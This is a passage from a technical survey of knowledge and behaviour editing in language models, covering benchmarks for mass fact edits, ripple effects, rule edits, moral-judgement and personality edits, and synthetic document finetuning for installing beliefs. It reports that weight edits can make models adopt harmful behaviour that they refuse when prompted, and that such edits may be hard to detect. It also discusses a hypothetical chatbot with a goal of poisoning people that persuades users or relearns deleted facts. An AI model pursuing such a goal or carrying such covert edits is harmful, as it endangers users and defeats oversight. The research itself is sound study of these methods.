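Their tests also help explain why published results on AlphaEdit disagree. AlphaEdit scored zero on every measure when it made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time, whereas Fang and colleagues had made 2,000 edits in only 20 updates. Batch size also mattered for other editors. An editor called HSE succeeded on 26.7% of edits to GPT-J when it made them one at a time and 82.4% when it made them in batches of 20. GEdit did not collapse in any setting, and Llama answered 64.7% of reworded questions correctly after GEdit had made 10,000 single edits. Even so, GPT-J's accuracy on unrelated CounterFact questions fell from 14.3% to 6.1%. Liu and colleagues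 count an answer as correct only if the model ranks it first, which makes all these figures lower than the older ones.

The long runs below used different data and scoring, so they do not form a ranking.

| Method and source | Model | Edits | Edits that worked | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, Suresh and Hariharan | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 from CounterFact, in batches | 69.4%, lenient scoring | MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 |
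| Batch-equivalent MEMIT, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* | Qwen3-8B | 10,000 from CounterFact, singly | 91.3%, strict scoring | MMLU 70.5%, against 72.5% after 1,000 edits |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* | Qwen3-8B | 10,000 from ZsRE, singly | 90.9%, strict scoring | MMLU 70.5%, against 73.5% after 1,000 edits |
| StableEdit, Ma and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 500,000 from WikiBigEdit, in batches of 100 | 72.4% | Five language tasks stayed near the original level through 30,000 edits |

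### Ten, a thousand or a million edits

Ten facts fit in a prompt. If they have to be in the weights, ROME still works at this scale, and Meng and colleagues found that with few edits, it held up slightly better than MEMIT when prompts were reworded. The danger is a single bad edit, so the operator should measure perplexity after each one and restore the previous weights if perplexity jumps.

With a thousand facts, the safest way to avoid sequential editing is to keep the original model and a list of all the facts, and to apply the whole list to the original as one batch whenever the list changes. At MEMIT's unoptimised speed of under three seconds per edit, this takes about 45 minutes, so it could run every night. The main alternative is localised fine-tuning on the full list. If facts have to be added as they arrive, the batch-equivalent rule has the best evidence so far, though only up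 to 10,000 edits. The operator should first test any method on the exact model to be edited, because AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. The tests should cover refusals and free writing as well as the edited facts.

A million facts belong in a database that the agent searches, even though editing them into the weights is now possible. Ma and colleagues ran sequences of up to two million edits. At the speeds they measured, a million edits would take about 19 hours with UltraEdit and 28 with StableEdit, compared with 70 days for AlphaEdit. But StableEdit's score had fallen to 72.4% by half a million edits, and an agent cannot identify which of its facts are faulty. An operator might reasonably edit in the few thousand facts that the agent uses constantly and leave the rest to retrieval.

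## Editing rules and the consequences of facts

Suppose an agent books meetings and prepares the payroll for a shipping company, Northgate Freight, which moves its only office from Chicago to Lisbon. An edit can change the triple (Northgate Freight, office, Chicago) to (Northgate Freight, office, Lisbon). But the agent also has to stop booking calls for 5 p.m. Chicago time, which is 11 p.m. in Lisbon, and start looking up Portuguese holidays and payroll taxes. Nobody wants to write a separate edit for each of these changes. A model that already knows Lisbon's time zone should work out the office's time zone from the new fact.

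### Ripple effects and chains of facts

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit's ripple effect as all the other triples a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, covers facts within two steps of the edited one and tests them in six ways.

| Test | What it checks | Northgate example |
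|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow from the meaning of the relation | The office is in Portugal |
| Compositionality I | The new fact combined with a fact about its object | The office is in Lisbon's time zone |
| Compositionality II | Another subject that leads to the edited fact | Ana's employer has its office in Lisbon |
| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | "Northgate" has its office in Lisbon too |
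| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question | If Lisbon is an additional office, the Chicago one still exists |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | The founder is the same person |

ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66%, even though Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the unedited model had answered correctly. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", scored 29 points higher than ROME on the first LLaMA model. In a sample of 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in about a fifth, declined to answer in 45% and made some other error in the rest. An edited agent might then schedule calls in neither Chicago time nor Lisbon time.

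*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains, using "multi-hop" questions that require two to four facts. One item changes the creator of the film WALL-E to James Watt and moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The question is then in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. To answer "Beijing", the model has to combine both edits with the fact that Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow.

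After MEMIT edited GPT-J, the model could recall each fact separately in 91.3% of the chains, but it answered only 7.0% of the chained questions correctly. Before the edits, it answered 40.5% of them correctly with the original facts. The scoring was generous, since Zhong and colleagues wrote three versions of each question and counted a success if the model got any of them right. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised ROME's score from 7.4% to 19.9%.

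*DeepEdit* (2024) found errors in the benchmark itself. In the 3,000-question subset most people used, the listed answers to 998 questions were wrong once the edits belonging to other questions were taken into account. This matters when an editor installs all the facts together, but it doesn't affect the GPT-J scores above, which come from editing one question's facts at a time. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024.

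### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Later studies found that the familiar direct editors had hardly improved at this, but that training a model to use the new fact helped a great deal. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) ran MQuAKE on Llama 3. *PropMEND* separated out the 31.9% of RippleEdits questions whose answers appeared in the edit itself, since a model can get those right by copying. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) gave every method the same 100 RippleEdits edits and had the models write their own answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

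| Test | Model | Best result from ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, where tested | New fact supplied as text | Method trained to use the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE, invented facts (Yao and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 17.6 | 16.1 | 57.3 |
| MQuAKE, real changes (Yao and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 8.4 | 50.1 | 81.4 |
| RippleEdits, answer not in the edit (*PropMEND*) | Llama 3.2 1B | 12.7 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
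| RippleEdits, 100 edits (Singh) | Qwen2.5 7B | 16.8 | 43.8 | – |

The unedited Qwen model scored 15.2% in Singh's test, slightly more than the 14.5% it scored after ROME's edits, so ROME did not improve its answers to questions about consequences.

The 81.4% may partly reflect what Llama 3 learned before editing. The real changes in MQuAKE date from between April 2021 and April 2023, and Llama 3 came out in 2024, so it may have learned many of them in training. The invented facts are a cleaner test. PropMEND's result also depends on its training. It trains its hypernetwork on questions about consequences, and on a second set of questions its accuracy fell from 64.0% with people, places and relations familiar from training to 17.7% with unfamiliar ones. Some RippleEdits failures may come from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than from the editing method, because answering can require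 a second fact that the model never learned. For example, a model that has learned that Keir Starmer is prime minister still cannot name the prime minister's siblings if it never learned who Starmer's siblings are.

Yao and colleagues offer an explanation for the weak direct edits. They propose that when a model is asked "What is the time zone of the city where Northgate has its office?", early layers work out "Lisbon" at the end of the phrase that describes the city. Attention then carries it to the last token, where later layers look up the time zone. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, they found this intermediate answer at the last token in 67.8% of the two-step questions that the model answered correctly, and it first appeared at layer 13 on average. Among questions whose second step the model always got wrong, whatever the first step was, they found it in only 17.7%, at layer 21 on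 average, which leaves few layers to use it. When they copied the intermediate answer to the last token, many of the failures disappeared.

ROME chooses its new value to make "Lisbon" the likely next word, which doesn't ensure that the model can use "Lisbon" as a step in further reasoning. CaKE therefore trains the model on small puzzles that require the new fact. For example, the model might read that every office in Lisbon uses green badges, then have to give the colour of Northgate's badges. Because the badge colours are made up, the puzzles don't give away the test answers.

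Agents often reason in writing before they act, which splits a long chain of facts into single questions. This helps some editing methods and hurts others. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores new facts in a memory that particular word sequences activate, so writing out an intermediate fact brings up the next update. Step-by-step reasoning improved its accuracy on chains of every length but lowered the accuracy of three other methods, including two forms of fine-tuning. Retrieval systems can also fail on these chains. Singh's first version searched the list of edits at every step and stopped when it found nothing, although most chains also contain unedited facts. It scored 5.0%, and letting the model answer the unedited steps from its own knowledge raised the score to 47.5%.

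An operator can also write out the consequences of an edit and edit them all into the model. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, gave each editor the related facts that should change along with the edit. Their editor, JNO, plans all these changes together and limits them where they would disturb facts that should stay the same. On Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalisation and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 60.5% and 55.7% for AlphaEdit. These are the best recent RippleEdits scores among the direct editors here, but they measure how well an editor installs consequences that someone has already worked out.

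### What a changed fact leaves open

Writing that list is harder than it looks. Northgate's move settles the office's time zone, but not where its staff pay tax, since some of them may have stayed in Chicago to work from home. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this is a general problem, which philosophers have long studied as belief revision. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, that fact doesn't determine whether it should conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian or that both come from somewhere else.

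The consequences of a fact also depend on the model's other beliefs, so two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same news. A triple leaves out context that a person would use, such as who reported the move and when. An operator who puts the news in a prompt faces the same uncertainty, but can add a sentence about the staff.

Many consequences are only probable. To find the chance that Ana now pays Portuguese tax, a careful reasoner would add up the possibilities:

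$$P(\text{Portuguese tax}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{Portuguese tax} \mid \text{office in } c)\,P(\text{office in } c)$$

Suppose a report that the office has moved from Chicago to Lisbon is 95% reliable, and that 80% of staff would pay Portuguese tax if the office were in Lisbon but only 2% would if it were still in Chicago. The probability that a given staff member pays Portuguese tax is then $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 0.76$. A benchmark that accepts only "yes" or "no" cannot check whether a model gives this probability.

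Some benchmarks treat likely consequences as certain. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) derive test questions automatically from patterns in a database. In their main example, an edit changes Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian. The test then counts "Australian" as the correct answer for her husband too, because spouses usually share a nationality. A model that still called him British would fail, though its answer would be sensible.

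Hase and colleagues trained a model with 83 million weights on sentences about a small artificial world in which, for example, where people studied affects which jobs they probably have. A separate program used the same sentences to calculate exactly what a rational agent should believe after each edit. The edits, made with rank-1 LoRA adapters, worked every time on the edited fact. But where the new fact should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. It often didn't accept the edited sentence when the words "is true" followed it. A model this small may be bad at logic, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better.

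### One rule in three forms

A formula determines its consequences much more fully than a fact about an office does. Anyone who accepts a new formula for the geometric mean can work out the answer for any two numbers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* uses this example, changing the formula from $\sqrt{ab}$ to the false $\sqrt{a+b}$. A model can express the rule in three forms, and editing only the formula may leave the other two unchanged.

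| Form | Original rule | Edited rule | Possible result of editing only the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $\sqrt{ab}$ | $\sqrt{a+b}$ | $\sqrt{a+b}$ |
| Description | The square root of the product | The square root of the sum | The square root of the product |
| Instance, for 16 and 9 | 12 | 5 | 12 |

Editing only the instance would be no better. The model could learn that the answer for 16 and 9 is 5 but still apply the old rule to 25 and 11, for which the new rule gives 6. Even a perfect edit of all three forms would conflict with other mathematics. The geometric mean of two positive numbers is never greater than their ordinary average, but under the new rule the geometric mean of 1 and 1 is about 1.41, above their average of 1. The model would have to reject that theorem or be inconsistent.

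The paper's dataset, RuleEdit-200, contains 200 rules from mathematics and introductory physics. Google's Gemini wrote the altered versions from a template, and a human annotator checked them. Causal tracing on four models linked formulas and descriptions to earlier layers and numerical instances to middle ones. In GPT-J, the peaks were at layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions and layers 13–15 for instances. In Llama 3 8B, they were closer together, at layers 7–9 and 15–16.

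The method, DMLE, builds on MEMIT. It makes one shared change in the early layers for the formula and the description, and a separate change in the middle layers for the instance. Each cell in the table gives two percentages. The first, rule understanding, measures whether the model holds the new rule consistently in all three forms. The second, instance portability, measures whether it applies the rule to numbers. Another language model did the grading.

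| Model | MEMIT | Rule in the prompt | DMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 11.3 / 23.1 | 18.9 / 30.9 | 84.9 / 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3 / 36.5 | 27.2 / 52.8 | 85.5 / 63.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 19.6 / 39.9 | 29.1 / 50.6 | 87.6 / 64.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4 / 26.6 | 28.0 / 38.6 | 45.9 / 41.2 |

ROME's rule understanding was between 9% and 20%, and GRACE's was about 2%.

Most of DMLE's improvement in rule understanding probably comes from receiving all three forms of each rule, rather than from the choice of layers. The other methods handled one form at a time, and the paper averaged their results. When the researchers edited all three forms in the same layers of Qwen2, rule understanding reached 82.5%. Choosing layers by form and sharing one update between the formula and the description added only five points, though it raised instance portability from 50.6% to 64.6%. The prompt baseline also used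 one form at a time, so the table doesn't show that DMLE beats a prompt that states the whole rule with an example.

DMLE is not very precise either. Its locality was between 34% and 52%, and on Llama 3 only 54.2% of its edits worked on the original prompts, compared with 95.2% when the rule was given in the prompt. Still, someone who edits a rule should include its formula, its description and some worked cases, which takes little extra work. An agent that sends its calculations to a calculator may need only the formula to be right.

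### Rules of conduct

All this evidence concerns rules that describe the world. A rule such as "never approve a refund above $500 without a manager" is an instruction that the agent follows or breaks, so it is neither true nor false. An editor could write it in three forms too, with holding a $620 refund and paying a $480 one as instances. But a model might recite all three forms correctly and still send the $620 when a customer insists. The edit has to change which command the agent issues, and only when a refund exceeds $500 and no manager has approved it.

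The closest example of a direct edit of this kind comes from robotics. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) corrected a robot's habit of letting go of an object too early, which came from misreading its instruction. The researchers replayed six of these mistakes with the original wording and with a more explicit one. They recorded how the layers' outputs differed, then calculated a weight change that makes the original wording produce the same outputs as the explicit one. In the part of the network that processes images and language, the typical change was only 1.7% of the size of a layer's weights. The same approach might be possible for a refund agent, by replaying past decisions with and without the policy in the prompt. But the robot's edit clarifies one instruction, while a refund policy imposes a limit that other people will try to get around.

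*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) tested an edit closer to a prohibition, changing selected weights so that models would resist instructions to lie. On a test of lying, the share of honest answers rose from roughly 65% to 85.0%. But four of the models also became 8 to 29 points less willing to make false statements for legitimate reasons, mostly because they corrected the facts instead. Choosing the weights using prompts about fiction or honest mistakes reduced lying more than choosing them using explicit instructions to lie. The edit seems to have discouraged false statements in general, whatever the reason for them, just as a refund agent with the equivalent fault would hold every refund.

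Conditional rules were hard to teach even in a toy setting. In a pilot reported in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026), a model played a game with colours and had to answer "neutral" whenever the made-up word "zentrium" appeared. The researchers first tried to teach the rule by training on labelled examples, but none of 12 runs reached their threshold of 90% accuracy. One version of the model answered only 25.3% of unrelated prompts correctly. Because ordinary training failed, the pilot is weak evidence about whether a direct edit could work.

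Rules that depend on judgement are even harder to specify. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) used direct edits to make a model evaluate things as a particular expert would. The edits shifted the model's judgements in small, useful ways but often failed when the expert's judgements were far from the model's own.

None of these edits installs a rule like the refund rule, which has a threshold and an exception. Developers can try to teach such a rule through training documents instead. Before writing an edit, documents or a prompt, though, somebody has to decide what the rule covers. For example, the refund rule's wording does not settle whether a manager has to approve a $900 refund that a customer requests as two payments of $450.

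## Editing moral judgements and personality

Honesty and kindness are harder to install with a direct edit than a refund limit, which specifies the action it restricts. They show only in what an agent does across many situations, so an editor has to pick one situation, change the model's response to it, and hope the change carries over to the right others. Huang and colleagues call this approach Behavior Editing, and in the broadest test of it they found that a single change can carry over surprisingly far.

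### Turning a moral choice into a triple

In one of their scenarios, a student discusses a finished group project with the other members. The good action is to give teammates credit, and the bad one is to exaggerate one's own part. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 condensed the scenario into the question "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" With this situation as the triple's subject, ROME can replace the behaviour the same way it replaces a president's name.

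Huang and colleagues call this behaviour-as-target editing. Judgement-as-target editing instead changes how the model judges an action. For example, if the subject is "taking credit for a teammate's work", the edit might change the object from "wrong" to "acceptable".

Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios from ten existing data sets, arranged in three tiers that draw on psychological theories of moral development.

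| Tier | What it tests | Sources | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral sensitivity | Noticing what matters morally in everyday situations | Social Chemistry 101 | 100 |
| Moral judgement | Judging or choosing when the right answer is fairly clear | Five sets from ETHICS, two from Jiminy Cricket (based on text games), and the clear cases in MoralChoice | 800 |
| Moral agency | Choosing in ambiguous dilemmas | The ambiguous cases in MoralChoice | 101 |

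Only the 201 MoralChoice scenarios offer a choice between distinct actions, so the researchers used those for behaviour edits and the other 800 for judgement edits. The unedited models did worse in the higher tiers, which Huang and colleagues attribute to harder problems. Some labels are also disputable. In one ambiguous case, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak, and the benchmark labels refusal as the good action. Many thoughtful people would choose the other action, but a model that chooses it loses a point for "moral accuracy".

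### Editing in both directions

The study compares ROME, masked fine-tuning (which trains only selected layers) and in-context editing. It covers nine open-weight and 20 closed models, but the main charts show weight edits to only five, all open models with seven or eight billion weights. The other 24 received the new behaviour in the prompt, so the results for models such as Claude and Gemini are evidence only about prompting.

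ROME and masked fine-tuning reliably produced the target answer, whether it was benevolent or harmful. In-context editing was less consistent. On the closed models, it worked much better for good behaviour than for harmful behaviour, because safety-trained models tend to refuse instructions to act unethically. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted harmful prompts better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. Those models are now old, and the paper presents efficacy in bar charts without exact percentages, so the ranking of methods is more useful than the size of the differences between them.

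The models did not resist harmful weight edits as they did harmful prompts. A weight edit changes the system that would have refused, so anyone who can download a model can try to make it worse. Huang and colleagues warn that users may find such edits hard to detect. They did not test any defences, and they plan to release the full benchmark only to vetted researchers.

Efficacy measures only whether the model gives the target answer in the edited scenario. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues found that LoRA, MEMIT and GRACE were about as effective as the main methods. GRACE's edits usually don't carry over to reworded questions, so its success here suggests that a model can score well by repeating a new answer to a familiar question.

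### When one edit changes many answers

The study's main result is that a single edit could shift a model's moral accuracy across a whole data set. The researchers measured this by testing the edited model on other scenarios and comparing its accuracy with the original model's. ROME and masked fine-tuning shifted accuracy more than in-context editing did. Within ETHICS, answers about justice and virtue changed most, followed by commonsense moral judgements and then answers about duties.

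The paper defines the scope of an edit as questions about the edited scenario, so an edit about shoplifting should not change answers about group projects. By that definition, this wider shift is a failure of locality, but the paper presents it as a capability of the method that carries risks.

An operator might well want some of this spread. Someone who stops an agent from lying about a group project presumably wants it to stop lying about expenses too. But the operator has to define the edit's scope as honesty from the start, and test cases both inside and outside that scope. A successful edit should change the answers about expenses but not those about euthanasia. An average over a hundred mixed scenarios can't show whether it did.

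The average also doesn't show why the answers changed. The data sets contain roughly equal numbers of good and bad cases, so a model that called every action acceptable would score about 50%. A harmful edit that lowers accuracy to around that level may have taught the model to approve of everything, or just to give the same answer every time. Only a fall well below 50% would show that the model was reversing its moral judgements. The open questions also share the words "How would you behave", and an edit could spread between questions through that wording. One check would be to ask the model how it would behave when choosing a sandwich. If the edit changes that answer too, it has probably not changed a value.

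### What the tests could not show

The models in these experiments are called agents, but they only answered questions about what they would do or judged what somebody else had done. They had no tools, and their choices had no effect on later events. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited to text. A model that says it would credit its teammates might still leave their names off a report when its task is to make its user look good.

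Other benchmarks come closer to testing how a model acts. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* uses MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games in which players can often gain by acting unethically. The researchers first trained agents to maximise their rewards in the games, then used classifiers to steer them towards ethical actions. This steering did not change the agents' weights, but researchers could use the same games to test whether an edited model keeps to its new value when it could gain by violating it.

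The evidence that edits leave other abilities intact is also weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on four tasks before and after editing, and averaged the results over five edits. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Before | After ROME or masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.6 | 99.4–99.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.2 | 61.0–61.8 |
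| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 33.0 | 32.7–33.5 |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.2 | 84.5–85.1 |

A score of 99.6% on GSM8K is not believable for this model. Meta's model card lists about 80% with step-by-step working, whereas this test's prompt told the model to answer in numerals and add no context. The gaps between scores fit a sample of 500 questions, which would mean two mistakes before editing and two or three afterwards. Perhaps the scoring accepted almost any number. If so, the test could detect only damage severe enough to stop the model from writing numbers at all.

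About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score about as well as Llama did before the edit. Natural Questions and NLI are more informative, and they suggest that these particular edits did little general harm. But five edits are too few to detect a rare, severe failure. If one edit in a hundred ruined the model, a sample of five would include no such edit 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues had found failures at about that rate or below when they made thousands of single ROME edits.

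### Rewording a moral judgement

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) examined more closely whether an edited judgement holds when the wording changes. They used GPT-4 to generate more than 1,200 edits from four ethical traditions: deontology (which judges actions by rules), utilitarianism, virtue ethics and care ethics. Each edit consists of an action, a verb and a judgement. For example, an edit might make "cheating on an exam" illustrate "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They applied the edits to GPT-2 XL and scored each editing method from 0 to 1.

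| Method | Edited prompt | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC (a side memory with its own small model) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| In-context editing with examples | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

ROME scores low on reworded actions because it computes its key from the subject, which here is the action phrase. "Committing academic dishonesty" produces a different key from "cheating on an exam", so an edit to one may not affect the other. People can describe an act of cheating in many more ways than they can name a country like Mexico.

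This makes the broad shift that Huang and colleagues found more puzzling. In their study, a ROME edit changes answers about different actions, while in the other study it usually fails to change answers when the same action is described differently. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the models differ greatly. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and has no chat training. But the results are a reason to doubt that a broad shift in answers follows the meaning of the edited judgement.

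Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA did best because moral reasoning is spread across more of a model's weights than facts are. That is possible, but LoRA could also have done best because it doesn't depend on a single subject key. The target answers are also odd for a study of values. One edit replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as what funding wildlife conservation protects, but it can protect both. Similarly, a model that calls cheating creative has not necessarily come to approve of it.

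The locality scores were nearly perfect for every method, but Ripa and Davies warn against relying on them. Their original measure gave identical results throughout, so they instead measured how much the probability of the old judgement changed on similar actions. If the model had given the exact word "irresponsibility" a probability of 0.1% before the edit, that probability could fall by only 0.1 percentage points, even if the edit removed the judgement completely.

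### Editing a personality

*Personality Editing for Language Models through Relevant Knowledge Editing* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces PALETTE, a method that edits how a model completes sentences about "I", a subject that comes up in almost any conversation. The edits are based on questions in the style of the Myers–Briggs test, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types and that many psychologists consider unreliable. One question asks whether emotional resonance or factual arguments persuade the model more. If the model continues the sentence "I usually feel more persuaded by" with "emotionally", the edit makes it continue with "factual" instead. Twelve such edits, made with MEMIT or a more stable version of ROME, push the model towards one side of a trait.

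The researchers then had the models reply to people describing emotional experiences, and GPT-4o judged which trait each reply expressed. The table shows the percentage of replies that expressed the target trait. "Thinking" means preferring logic to feeling. The edits use the ROME version.

| Model and target trait | Unedited | Edited | Prompt only | Edit and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Thinking | 36.5 | 62.0 | 30.5 | 66.5 |
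| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Extraversion | 41.0 | 52.4 | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Thinking | 38.1 | 44.4 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Extraversion | 47.6 | 48.5 | 69.9 | 71.1 |

The small Qwen model became less logical when a prompt told it to be logical, and the edit corrected that. The edit beat the prompt on five of the eight traits for Qwen but on none for Mistral. Adding the edit to the prompt gave the highest score every time, though often by only about a point on Mistral. Prompting seems to catch up with editing quickly as models get better at following instructions, and both models are very small by current standards.

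The edit made the model somewhat less responsive to contrary instructions. Hwang and colleagues prompted the edited and unedited versions of Qwen to show the opposite trait, then compared their replies in pairs. The edited model showed the opposite trait more strongly in only 6% to 39% of pairs, depending on the trait. This is useful to an operator who wants a steady tone, but it makes the tone harder to change later with a prompt.

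Adding more edits did not always strengthen the trait. On Qwen, the rate for Thinking rose from 51.5% with four edits to 62.0% with twelve, then fell to 60.1% with sixteen. All of the edits share the subject "I", so they may interfere with one another as several facts about Mexico do. The interference may be weaker here because the question comes before "I" in each prompt, and attention can carry some of the question's content into the key.

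The edited replies mostly remained natural and coherent, except in the version edited towards Perceiving (a preference for spontaneity over planning). This version also did worst on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. It solved roughly 16 of them (a score of 0.10), compared with roughly 23 (0.14) before editing. Hwang and colleagues call such differences negligible, but the original model solved so few problems that its score could not have fallen far.

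### Copying an expert's judgement

An operator may want an agent to share somebody's professional judgement as well as their tone. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* used AlphaEdit to make Llama 3.1 8B score business proposals as each of nine experts would. The experts had rated the proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness, and the model had to match their scores exactly.

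The first edit raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%. Accuracy peaked at 25.4% after six edits and then fluctuated. AlphaEdit beat a LoRA adapter for five of the nine experts, by at most five points. LoRA beat AlphaEdit by 25.6 points for one of the other four.

Giving the editor more information about an expert usually made the result worse. The most successful edits used only the expert's professional background. When the researchers added the scoring criteria that experts said they used, accuracy improved for one expert, stayed the same for another and fell for the remaining seven, in one case by 13 points. Experts may not know exactly how they reach their scores, or the criteria they described may differ from those they had applied earlier. Editing a written statement of a value into a model may therefore not instill that value as intended.

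Average accuracy also varied widely across the six qualities, from between 33% and 37% for technical validity, market size and specificity to below 10% for innovativeness, competitive advantage and the need for the product. The paper's explanation is that a reader can judge the easier qualities from the proposal itself, while the others require outside knowledge or value judgements. Market size fits this explanation badly, since estimating it normally requires outside knowledge too.

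Part of the difficulty is that the experts' own judgements changed. When they rated some of the proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores stayed the same. This figure is rough, since the percentages would fit a sample as small as eight scores. But if it is close to right, even a perfect copy of an expert's first judgements would often disagree with the same expert three months later, so the 25% result looks less like a failure of editing.

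### Does a new judgement make a new value?

Before building CounterMoral, Ripa argued in *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* that editing facts cannot guarantee that a model is safe. He imagined developers trying to stop a chatbot from helping people find poisonous mushrooms by overwriting everything it knows about where the mushrooms grow. If the chatbot has a goal of getting people poisoned, that goal survives the edits. The chatbot could still persuade users that all wild mushrooms are safe, or relearn the missing facts from a document a user supplies.

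Decision theory offers a neat way to separate the two kinds of edit. Suppose an agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

$$V(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is how likely the agent thinks outcome $o$ is after action $a$, and $U(o)$ is how much it values that outcome. A factual edit changes $P$, and a value edit changes $U$. For example, an agent that sells used vans and cares only about sales hides faults because it expects honest descriptions to put buyers off. If an edit makes it believe that buyers reward honesty, it will start to disclose faults. But it will hide them again when a buyer seems likely to walk away, because it still cares only about sales.

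The mushroom argument applies most strongly to a model that already has a harmful goal. Removing the facts would still prevent some harm from a chatbot that only answers what people ask. As a remedy, Ripa proposed extending editing to goals and actions, and testing the results in settings such as the MACHIAVELLI games. CounterMoral and Behavior Editing take up part of that proposal by editing judgements and actions.

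This answers the objection only if an edited judgement affects what the model does. A model could learn to complete "blackmailing a shoplifter is" with "acceptable" and still refuse to blackmail anyone. Huang and colleagues found no substantial difference in effectiveness between behaviour edits and judgement edits, but they tested each type of edit on questions of the same type. A more revealing experiment would edit the model's judgement of blackmail, give it the tools to blackmail a shoplifter and something to gain from doing so, and check whether the edit changes its actions.

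It is also unclear whether language models represent anything like $P$ and $U$ separately. The same matrices contribute to both, and factual edits can have moral side effects. Suresh and Hariharan found that thousands of factual edits made Llama 3 worse at telling which requests to refuse. Developers who want a model to learn a value and the reasons for it usually train it on documents instead of editing it.

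### When edits add up to a different agent

An operator who repeatedly edits an agent's tone and judgements may end up with an agent that nobody approved. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* compares this to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. The essay suggests that small factual edits usually don't change a model's identity, while large or repeated changes to its tone, worldview or moral views can produce a distinctly different agent. It sorts edits into four types: rewriting a single fact, shifting a whole relation (such as every country's capital), reorganising the model's concepts, and changing its persona or style of reasoning. It places ROME and MEMIT in the first group, and safety training mostly in the last two.

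The experimental results don't fit those boundaries. Huang and colleagues shifted a model's moral answers in general with one ROME edit, and PALETTE changed a model's apparent personality with twelve edits in about 27 seconds. The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to whether a neural network is still the same model. PALETTE leaves nearly all of a model's weights unchanged, yet the model may talk quite differently. In the repair experiment by Fan and colleagues, eight rows of the model had new numbers afterward but worked much as they had before.

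For an operator, it matters more whether earlier tests and approvals still apply, and that depends on the agent's behaviour. Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a large change. Suppose each of 50 edits alters 1% of the agent's answers to moral questions, chosen independently. Every edit would pass a check that allows changes of up to 2%, but by the end the share of answers that had changed at least once would be

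$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

The operator should therefore keep the original agent's answers to a fixed set of moral questions, and compare every later version with those.

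## Installing beliefs and values by training on written documents

Document training starts from a written account, which can include details that a one-sentence direct edit leaves out, such as what happened to Northgate Freight's staff and payroll when the company moved. A language model expands the account into thousands of invented news stories, memos and forum posts. The model being edited then trains on these documents by predicting the next token, as it did in pretraining.

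Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) applies this to a model that can already chat. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed a recipe that several later teams have started from.

### The recipe

1. Someone writes a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For Northgate, it would give the date of the move and the reasons for it, and say which staff stayed in Chicago.
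2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks or news articles. It then thinks of particular documents of each type and writes them.
3. A language model criticises each document and rewrites it.
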